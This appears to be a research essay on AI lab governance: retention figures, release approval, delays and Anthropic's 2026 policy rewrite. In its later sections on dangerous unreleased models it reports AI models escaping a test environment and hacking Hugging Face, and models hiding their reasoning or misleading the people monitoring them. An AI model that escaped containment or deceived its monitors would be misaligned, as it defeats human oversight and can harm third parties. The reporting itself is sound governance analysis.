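If researchers generally disliked checks on their leaders, the labs with the strongest outside oversight bodies should have more trouble keeping researchers. The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks more than 650 million professionals. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, SignalFire counted how many of the people who joined each company between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later.

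*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, leaving out managers, interns and nontechnical staff. It compared how many people each lab hired with how many left.

| Lab | Outside body over its leaders | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
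| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Trust | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | None | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | None | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

Neither measure shows a consistent difference between labs with different governance. DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its recruits as Anthropic did, and OpenAI did little better than Meta. In Zeki's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI are much further apart than OpenAI and Meta.

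The retention figures have other problems. Anthropic set up its trust in 2023, after the people in SignalFire's sample had joined, so the trust can't have attracted them, though it may have helped keep them there. The strict noncompete agreements that Fortune (2025) describes may have raised DeepMind's figure by delaying moves to rivals. Meta's figure probably covers the whole company, which laid off thousands of people in 2022 and 2023. SignalFire (2026) left Meta out of its comparison of AI labs because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta AI separately. It also published no retention figures for individual labs.

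SignalFire also found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, and nearly 11 times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic. Such ratios can partly reflect differences in the labs' sizes. If one lab has 5,000 engineers and another has 500, and 1 percent of each lab's engineers move to the other, 50 people go one way and five go the other. SignalFire acknowledged that it would expect some of the imbalance, since Anthropic was a fashionable startup and DeepMind had a larger staff who had been there longer.

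Growth distorts Zeki's measure in a similar way, because a lab that is expanding quickly makes many hires for each departure even if plenty of people leave. A rough correction is

share of starting staff who leave = growth rate / (hires per departure − 1).

Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152 percent a year at Anthropic since 2022 and 97 percent a year at OpenAI. If both labs grew at those rates in 2025, the number of people who left that year was about 7 percent of the staff Anthropic had at the start of the year and 21 percent of the staff OpenAI had. Faster growth therefore explains only part of Anthropic's lead in retention.

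Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Evidently, neither strong outside bodies that check a lab's leaders nor Meta's founder control deterred these recruits.

Academic work adds little on this point so far. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) uses 2022 data on whole companies, so it can't distinguish DeepMind from the rest of Alphabet. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) looks at the labs themselves and finds that people focused on safety tend to leave for Anthropic or new ventures, while more commercially minded people stay at OpenAI or return to it.

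### What Meta's money bought

In June 2025, after Meta released a poorly received model, Mark Zuckerberg began recruiting a new research group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported offers worth more than $100 million in the first year, and cited a WIRED report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* quoted a Meta spokesperson who said such reports were false. If the $300 million figure is right, ten packages of that size would cost $750 million a year, about 1 percent of Meta's capital spending in 2025.

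Meta's offers attracted many people. According to Sohail, a leaked list named 44 members of its superintelligence group, 40 percent of whom had worked at OpenAI. Sohail also reported an Anthropic co-founder's claim that his colleagues had turned Meta down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, refused to match Meta's offers because he thought this would be unfair to equally talented colleagues who hadn't received one (OODA Loop). He told an interviewer that Meta was trying to buy something money couldn't buy, "alignment with the mission" (Fortune, 2025). But a handful of the group's first recruits came from Anthropic and Google, according to Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*.

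Some people left quickly. Gizmodo cited a count of at least eight departures within about two months, though some of them had been at Meta for years. The Verge's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* found that only one active member had left the core research team by then, and that two others whose exits were reported had never started there. Meta named Shengjia Zhao, a recruit from OpenAI, chief scientist of the group after he reportedly threatened to go back to OpenAI, according to The Decoder. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that several prized recruits had left by August 2026, some of them for OpenAI.

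Meta kept hiring, however, and gained three more prominent OpenAI researchers and several people from Thinking Machines. Its new group's first model, released in April 2026, trailed two Chinese open models on most benchmarks. In July, Kan and colleagues still thought Meta had the best chance of catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic, because it had data and computing power as well as talent.

A lab can spend heavily on researchers without a founder in control. Google, under a hired chief executive, paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of his startup's team, but Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

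### Departures from xAI and Thinking Machines

All 11 of Musk's co-founders at xAI have left. Christian Szegedy left in February 2025, and most of the others followed in early 2026. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reports that Jimmy Ba resigned in February amid tension over demands to improve the models' performance. The last two left in March. One of them, Ross Nordeen, later joined Anthropic, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic CEO急了* (新智元, 2026).

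A shortage of money or chips can't easily explain the co-founders' departures from xAI. SpaceX had just bought the company, which had one of the world's largest computing clusters, with more than 200,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Musk reorganized xAI in February and told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). A month later he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported.

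The Next Web blames the co-founders' departures on the way Musk ran xAI. That would be a drawback of founder control, since no one at the company could make him manage differently. But the merger may also have made the co-founders rich enough to leave, and weak products gave them less reason to stay.

Thinking Machines, where Murati reportedly has the deciding vote, lost four co-founders within a year. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and Thinking Machines and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of Zoph's exit. Lilian Weng left in July, citing her health, and within days The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI.

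Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, consider several causes of the departures: larger pay packages elsewhere, shares that staff could sell sooner, a shortage of chips and uncertainty about products. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff told them that money mattered most. None of these explanations involves Murati's voting power.

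By April 2026, five members of the original group had gone to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI, according to The Next Web (2026). The six who joined Meta or xAI therefore moved from one founder-controlled company to another.

### Safety researchers who left OpenAI

Anthropic's seven co-founders all came from OpenAI. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, left in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged the criticism and said OpenAI had more to do. Later that month, TIME reported that Leike had joined Anthropic.

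In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of OpenAI's governance team, helped organize an open letter by current and former AI lab employees. He said OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI first. The letter argued that custom corporate structures were not enough to overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the group's specific allegations were thin, possibly because agreements with OpenAI limited what the signers could disclose.

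The handicap argument predicts complaints about interference, but these people complained that their lab was too careless, even though a nonprofit controlled it. They are not typical of all researchers, since someone who leaves for a bigger salary has little reason to write an open letter, but a lab with weak checks could lose people like them.

Anthropic has faced the same complaint, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust did not reassure Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, enough to keep him. He resigned in 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026).

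### Pay, computing power, colleagues and trust

Equity could explain much of Anthropic's success in keeping people. Shares worth $10 million at its February 2026 valuation were worth more than $30 million at the November listing, even after dilution from the new shares it sold in between. An employee who refused a huge offer from Meta may have been loyal to the mission, but may also have expected to make a lot of money by staying. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, which gives a partial test. If many researchers leave once they can sell, the prospect of a listing was probably keeping them.

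Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining Anthropic for the right reasons, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic doesn't negotiate pay, and one applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety and its stock fell to zero. Such questions may help Anthropic select people who care about its mission, but candidates can also learn what the company wants to hear.

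Computing power matters to researchers, though xAI's experience suggests it isn't enough to keep them. Colleagues matter too. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his former collaborators soon followed. When people move in groups like this, three departures may reflect one decision, so counting each person separately can overstate the evidence.

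DeepMind's staff gave Nolan other reasons: rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the race and the appeal of shares in companies about to list. Some researchers also disliked tighter limits on publishing and pressure to work on products. Those limits are a form of interference, but managers imposed them, not a board protecting the public.

Explanations of why researchers choose a lab rarely mention governance itself. Axios' June report on Google's loss of researchers says that top researchers consider whether a lab's leaders will use their power responsibly, along with pay, computing power and the lab's prospects. But a researcher who trusts the leaders may not care whether anyone can overrule them. Even Amodei's account of why recruits chose Anthropic doesn't mention its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Public surveys asking researchers whether a board or trust affected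 their choice are hard to find.

Without such surveys, we can't separate the effect of governance from other reasons researchers join or leave. Anthropic has a trust, but it also has strong models, fast-growing equity and a reputation for safety. Musk's control of xAI is equally hard to separate from his way of managing people. A better test would follow one lab before and after a change in its governance. But Anthropic's founders gained their extra votes just as the company went public, so either event could explain a change in departures.

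### Researchers as a check on executives

Researchers have since used their leverage to demand more caution. Curi reports that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had criticized. Employees also say they helped persuade the company to cooperate with state lawmakers on regulation, but OpenAI attributes its policy positions mainly to how fast its technology is advancing. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation to keep their best researchers.

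Researchers' threats to quit can therefore strengthen a formal check on a lab's leaders as well as defeat one. In 2023, such a threat protected OpenAI's chief executive from his board. If Anthropic's researchers were prepared to leave whenever managers defied the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the trust would have far more influence than its legal powers alone give it.

This leverage has limits. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi took as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent. Some researchers also expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI systems do more of the building of new models. If that happens, boards will find it easier to dismiss a popular leader, and leaders to ignore staff who want more caution.

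## Whether approval steps slow model releases

A formal approval step could slow every release, while pressure from researchers can delay a particular model. If checks put a lab at a disadvantage, delays before public release should be longest at labs where a body outside management has to approve the model.

After training a model, a lab's staff test what it can do and add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Then someone decides whether to release the model. Labs differ mostly in who makes that decision and whether anyone outside management can object.

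### How OpenAI approves a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical, for abilities such as hacking. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's own leaders make up the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends those safeguards. The outside check is therefore the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can veto a release.

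The Decoder reported in 2024 that senior managers would brief OpenAI's safety committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Its members then were Zico Kolter, the director Adam D'Angelo, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. None of them manages OpenAI, but they all serve part-time, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines what the committee can block.

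The people who test OpenAI's models work for management, so the committee depends largely on evidence from employees whom management can reassign. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that about 200 people at the company worked on safety, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) courtroom report. OpenAI has since broken up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

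Microsoft also had a say in OpenAI's early releases through a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had members from both companies and was set up to approve models above a certain capability level. This check came from a business partner rather than a body independent of management. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI researcher, testified that Microsoft had offered a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model was very risky, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents for more powerful ones.

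OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told them in late 2022 that the joint board had cleared three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

OpenAI spent much less time testing its models as competition grew. The company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. In 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into a week, and in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting only days. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI throughout this period, but that did not stop managers from cutting the time for tests.

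### Who decides at the other labs

Anthropic's release decisions fall under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven co-founders, took that post in 2024. Under the version of the policy in force at the time, he and Dario Amodei made the final decisions.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, but only if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that a model adds little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. Williams and Freund suggest that the board should also have to approve every model above a certain capability, which they think would be a relatively small burden.

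Google DeepMind's published reports describe reviews by internal councils of senior staff. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later.

Meta's 2025 risk framework leaves the final judgment to senior managers. xAI's 2025 framework assigns each risk to a staff member. Axios, summarizing an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, reported that neither company had committed to safety monitoring. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety results about six weeks later. Neither company has said how long its internal review takes.

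### What a two-week review would cost

Suppose a lab releases a new flagship model every 150 days. If a committee waits for testing to end and then takes 14 days to decide, the cycle grows to 164 days, an increase of about 9 percent. If its members follow the tests as they happen and need only two extra days, the cycle grows by about 1 percent.

Under the contest formula from earlier, the lab with the 14-day review would win 29 percent of the time against an otherwise equal rival at k = 10, compared with 47 percent for the lab with the two-day review. At k = 50, the figures are 1 and 34 percent. A lab can therefore avoid most of the disadvantage by scheduling the review well, without taking any power from the committee.

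A committee that intervenes only occasionally also causes little delay on average. If it delayed two in ten releases by 14 days each, the average delay would be 2.8 days, just under 2 percent of the cycle.

Safety requirements can slow a lab more than the approval step does. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models use to run. If this extra computing were the bottleneck in a 50-day training run, the run would take 60 days. A founder who wanted the same monitoring would face the same delay.

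### Why models have been late

The best-documented recent delay was to OpenAI's Astra model. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that other models had escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On August 7, it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking.

After the attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest training run for longer. That run resumed on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The release came 27 days after the August announcement, but OpenAI never gave an original release date, so the length of the delay is unclear.

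Management announced these decisions, but its own researchers may have pushed it to act. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Researchers' concerns also led OpenAI to hold back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

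Anthropic said in August that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. But in April it had withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* called it the first major language model since GPT-2 in 2019 to have its general release delayed for fear of disrupting society.

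The table sorts documented cases from 2023 to 2026 by their main reported cause.

| Cause | Lab and model | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board or committee | OpenAI, two models it has not named | The safety committee formally requested delays of unknown length |
| Managers' choice | Meta, Voicebox, 2023 | Meta withheld this speech generator because people could misuse it |
| Managers' choice | OpenAI, open-weight model, 2025 | Altman postponed it in July for more safety tests; OpenAI released it in August |
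| Managers' choice | Anthropic, Mythos Preview, 2026 | Only selected organizations got access at first |
| Managers' choice | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI slowed development and release to add safeguards |
| Managers' choice | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI held it back after its researchers raised concerns |
| Technical trouble | Meta, Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025 | Meta postponed it repeatedly because it had improved too little |
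| Technical trouble | xAI, Grok 3.5, 2025 | Musk promised it for May, then skipped it and released Grok 4 in July |
| Shortage of computing power | OpenAI, GPT-4.5, 2025 | Many subscribers waited about a week because OpenAI had too few chips |
| Shortage of computing power | DeepSeek, R2, 2025 | DeepSeek reportedly failed to train it on Huawei chips |
| Government | Google, Bard, 2023 | Irish privacy regulators' questions delayed its launch in the European Union by about a month |
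| Government | Meta, AI assistant, 2024–2025 | Meta put off its European launch for about nine months after a request from the Irish regulator |

Founder-controlled labs can also miss their release dates by months. Zuckerberg and Musk didn't need anyone's permission to release Behemoth or Grok 3.5, but the models weren't ready. These delays were as long as many that labs blamed on safety, and longer than the 14-day review in the example.

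Labs usually give the reasons for delays themselves, and safety is a more flattering reason than weak results or too few chips. A delay can also have several causes. OpenAI previewed its video generator Sora in February 2024 and released it that December. A senior manager said Sora needed a better model, more safeguards and more computing power.

Government decisions can delay any lab's releases, however the lab is governed. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (June 2026) reported that investors and executives wanted clear rules to replace case-by-case decisions about access to frontier models. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic were also dealing with a voluntary federal review of their models, and the government had not published details of the review.

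### How often labs release flagship models

The number of releases depends heavily on what counts as a new model. The table covers 2024 and 2025 because in 2026 labs gave several models to selected partners first, which makes their release dates unclear. It includes a general-purpose language model if the lab gave it a new name or version number, opened it to the public, and presented it as the lab's best so far for general use or reasoning. A preview and its finished model count as one release. The table excludes smaller versions, specialized coding models and updates under an old name.

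| Lab | Models | Number | Average interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 7 | 3.4 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | 7 | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek | V2, V2.5, V3, R1, V3.1, V3.2 | 6 | 4 months |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 1.5 Pro, 2.0, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | 5 | 4.8 months |
| xAI | Grok 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 4.1 | 5 | 4.8 months |
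| Meta | Llama 3, 3.1, 4 | 3 | 8 months |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with the strongest outside bodies, released flagship models most often. A slightly different rule for counting releases could change any lab's total by one or two, and some of these releases were small improvements. The count also can't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic would have released more models without their checks. But if those checks had caused long delays at every release, they would have struggled to keep up this pace.

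### Models that may be too dangerous to release

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described a harder problem than slow review. They said many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Those models are far more powerful than the public ones, and internal tests have shown that they are difficult or impossible to control. Some hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a misleading account of it.

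Some staff think the companies can solve the problem, while others want them to stop training new models. The companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Several employees told Mills that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that their leaders would put profits first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither company said that a board or trust had required these measures.

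If labs keep their best models for internal use, a check that applies only at release will miss them. The Hugging Face attack came from models being tested, so a committee that reviewed only finished products could not have prevented it. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible. The safety committee's remit covers development as well as release, but it can act only on problems it learns about, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI had told it about earlier failures to contain its models.

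A lab can also benefit from a model it never sells. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased system called Model 2 for coding and other work in August 2026. Anthropic called it a routine experimental version that it had no plans to release. A blocked release would cost a lab revenue, but the model could still help its researchers build the next one. The lab might therefore fall behind its rivals by less than the delay suggests, while the public would still face the risks of internal use. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Toner wants public release to stop being the main point at which anyone checks a model's safety.

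### Delays that came from outside management

OpenAI is the only lab whose own outside body is publicly known to have delayed models. In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the safety committee had ever halted a release, according to Fortune (2025). Six months later, he testified that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and had delayed other models many times by asking for more information before its final review.

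Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee's review works more like an approval step in practice than on paper, because models seem to wait until it is finished. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority, so the delays show that it can affect release dates, but not that it can overrule managers who are determined to go ahead.

Kolter did not name the delayed models or say how long the delays lasted, so it is not known how much they set OpenAI back. Even with the delays, OpenAI tied with Anthropic for the most flagship releases in 2024 and 2025, with seven each. Six of OpenAI's seven came after the committee became independent in September 2024.

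No public record shows Anthropic's trust delaying a model, but such a delay might not have become public. Outsiders learned of the OpenAI committee's requests only because its chair testified in a lawsuit, and Anthropic's trustees have never had to testify. Anthropic's founders did delay a model without the trust. They had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, held it back partly because they feared speeding up the race, and released it in March 2023, months before they set up the trust.

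## Whether AI labs keep their checks over time

A lab can keep pace with its rivals for years and still lose its checks. Competition could make checks on leaders rarer in several ways:

- A lab with checks runs out of money and closes.
- A larger company buys the lab or hires its staff, who then answer to the larger company's leaders.
- The lab's leaders convert it into an ordinary company.
- The lab keeps its trust or board, but its leaders loosen the rules.
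- Founders of new labs never create an outside body in the first place.

No lab with a strong outside body overseeing it has closed so far, so the evidence comes from takeovers, conversions, rewritten policies and new companies. The effect of new companies is easy to overlook because no existing lab gives up its outside body. If two of six leading labs have outside bodies and four new labs start without them, the share falls from 33 to 20 percent.

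### Slower growth is not extinction

Suppose checked labs and founder-controlled labs start out equal in total size. The checked labs grow 90 percent a year and the others grow 100 percent. After t years, the checked labs' share of the total is

share = 1.9ᵗ / (1.9ᵗ + 2ᵗ).

After five years they still hold about 44 percent and are nearly 25 times their original size. Their share falls to 37 percent after ten years and 26 percent after 20, and takes 43 years to fall below 10 percent.

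If a lab needs some minimum size to compete, growing more slowly than that minimum will eventually put it out of business. Suppose the cost of training a leading model doubles every year, and a lab with checks on its leaders starts with twice the money it needs. If its budget grows 90 percent a year, it can keep up for about 13 years. If its budget grows 70 percent a year, it falls short after a little over four. A lab with a small handicap therefore has plenty of time to recover, unless customers or investors abandon every lab but the leader.

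### DeepMind and Inflection

DeepMind's founders tried for years to limit Google's control of the lab and failed. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders negotiated a ban on military uses of their technology and an ethics board, whose members Google never named. Later they sought a separate legal structure, possibly one that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind had little to bargain with because it lost £477 million in 2019 and relied on Google to pay for its research.

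Google has since drawn DeepMind closer. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026 and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations and reports directly to Sundar Pichai, but does not have the title of chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google was partly absorbing the lab. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

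The reorganization came after Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model missed three release dates, which fits the prediction that companies loosen constraints when they fall behind. But DeepMind never had the power to overrule Google, so it lost some independence rather than a formal check.

Google also abandoned its limits on military work. In 2018 it pledged not to build AI for weapons, but in February 2025 it removed that pledge from its published principles. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider, and in May some of DeepMind's London staff began trying to unionize. By August, Google had declined to recognize the union voluntarily.

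Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, was a public benefit corporation that had raised about $1.5 billion. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection continued under new management and switched to selling AI to businesses. It still had a legal duty to consider the public, but most of the people who had built its models now worked for Microsoft.

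Inflection's legal form probably didn't cause its failure. Its chatbot, Pi, had far fewer users than ChatGPT, and its computing costs were very high. But its case shows that being a public benefit corporation offers little protection, because a buyer can hire the researchers and leave the corporation behind.

### xAI's change of status

Musk dropped xAI's status as a public benefit corporation while the company was expanding. Nevada's records date the change to May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarizes a CNBC report. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit purpose. xAI announced a $6 billion funding round the same month, so investors may have asked for the change, but public evidence that they did is hard to find.

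The change freed xAI from certain social and environmental obligations but did not remove anyone who could overrule Musk. The episode is therefore weak evidence that competition eliminates checks on leaders, but it shows how easily a founder can drop a voluntary commitment.

### OpenAI's conversion and Musk's lawsuit

Fortune (2025) reported that former employees and other charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control. OpenAI's leaders later gave up the plan. The attorneys general had leverage because the law requires a charity to use its assets for its stated purpose. Fortune also reported that Altman thought an ordinary corporate structure might make fundraising simpler.

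*OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* says the negotiations over OpenAI's reorganization lasted 18 months. OpenAI's leaders and many of its investors wanted a more conventional company, but public officials helped preserve the nonprofit's power to choose the directors. Anthropic was never a charity, so public officials don't protect its trust in the same way.

Musk, who helped start OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure. He asked the court to end that structure and to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury took two hours to find that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge agreed and dismissed the claims.

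Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He owns a competing lab, so he also had a commercial reason to want OpenAI's conversion reversed.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic kept its trust but withdrew its best-known promise, which was to pause development and release if a model's safeguards weren't ready. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards a model would need once it crossed each threshold.

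Williams and Freund point out that the promise always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to act.

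Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Subject | Old policy | New policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards not ready | Pause development and release | No promise to pause |
| Rivals' behavior | Start with strict safeguards, and lower them if rivals don't match them | Keep existing safeguards, and add stricter ones if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
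| Theft of models by foreign governments | Stronger security required for more capable models | Stronger security recommended for the industry |
| A model that can replace a junior AI researcher | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risks acceptable | No such requirement at that level |
| Public information | Reports on individual models | Overall risk reports every three to six months, and a list of nonbinding safety goals |

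Anthropic also promised to try to match a rival's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. The new policy no longer mentions hacking, which the old one listed as an ability to watch. Yet in April Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's managers were evidently willing to be more cautious than the policy required.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy, and how critics replied

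Jared Kaplan cited competition, telling TIME that rivals were "blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they didn't persuade other companies or governments to act. It also said that politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, it said that one company could not provide some of the strictest safeguards alone, citing a finding by the research organization RAND that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

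The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to play down danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund, writing on the Centre for the Governance of AI's research blog, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they would rather the company be honest about that than make a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

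But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation and might have brought in regulators, while a report admitting high risk probably won't. They also worry that other companies will weaken their policies. Eleven companies had adopted policies similar to Anthropic's since 2023.

Harsher critics complained that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding, and that people had relied on this when deciding where to work. If a company can rewrite a promise once it becomes burdensome, they argued, the promise was never binding. They also disputed that a careful lab has to keep up with careless ones, since a lab that moves as fast may no longer be more careful. Some noted that the people defending the change stood to become very rich from Anthropic's growth.

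Supporters replied that a pause by Anthropic alone would have helped its rivals raise money and recruit, and would have made the company look alarmist. Both sides could agree on regulation. Williams and Freund argue that if no company can be careful alone without falling too far behind its rivals, Anthropic should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone.

The change is good evidence that competition can weaken a lab's safety commitments. It is weaker evidence about checks on leaders, because a founder with complete control could have made the same promise and withdrawn it. Anthropic wasn't short of money, having raised $30 billion that month. It said it wanted to change the policy before its models reached the higher thresholds, so its leaders acted on a disadvantage they expected but had not yet suffered.

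### Whether the board or the trust approved it

An earlier version of the policy said the board would approve changes "in consultation with" the trust, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. The last revision before the rewrite, in May 2025, changed only a footnote, so that rule should still have applied. If Anthropic followed it, the board approved the rewrite after consulting the trustees, who had no veto. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a decision by either body.

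The trust did not yet control the board. When Chris Liddell joined, Anthropic listed six directors: Liddell, Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. The trust had chosen at most three of them. If all three had opposed the rewrite, the vote would have been tied. Dario Amodei could then have decided it if the tie-breaking rule that loops found in the company's charter was already in force.

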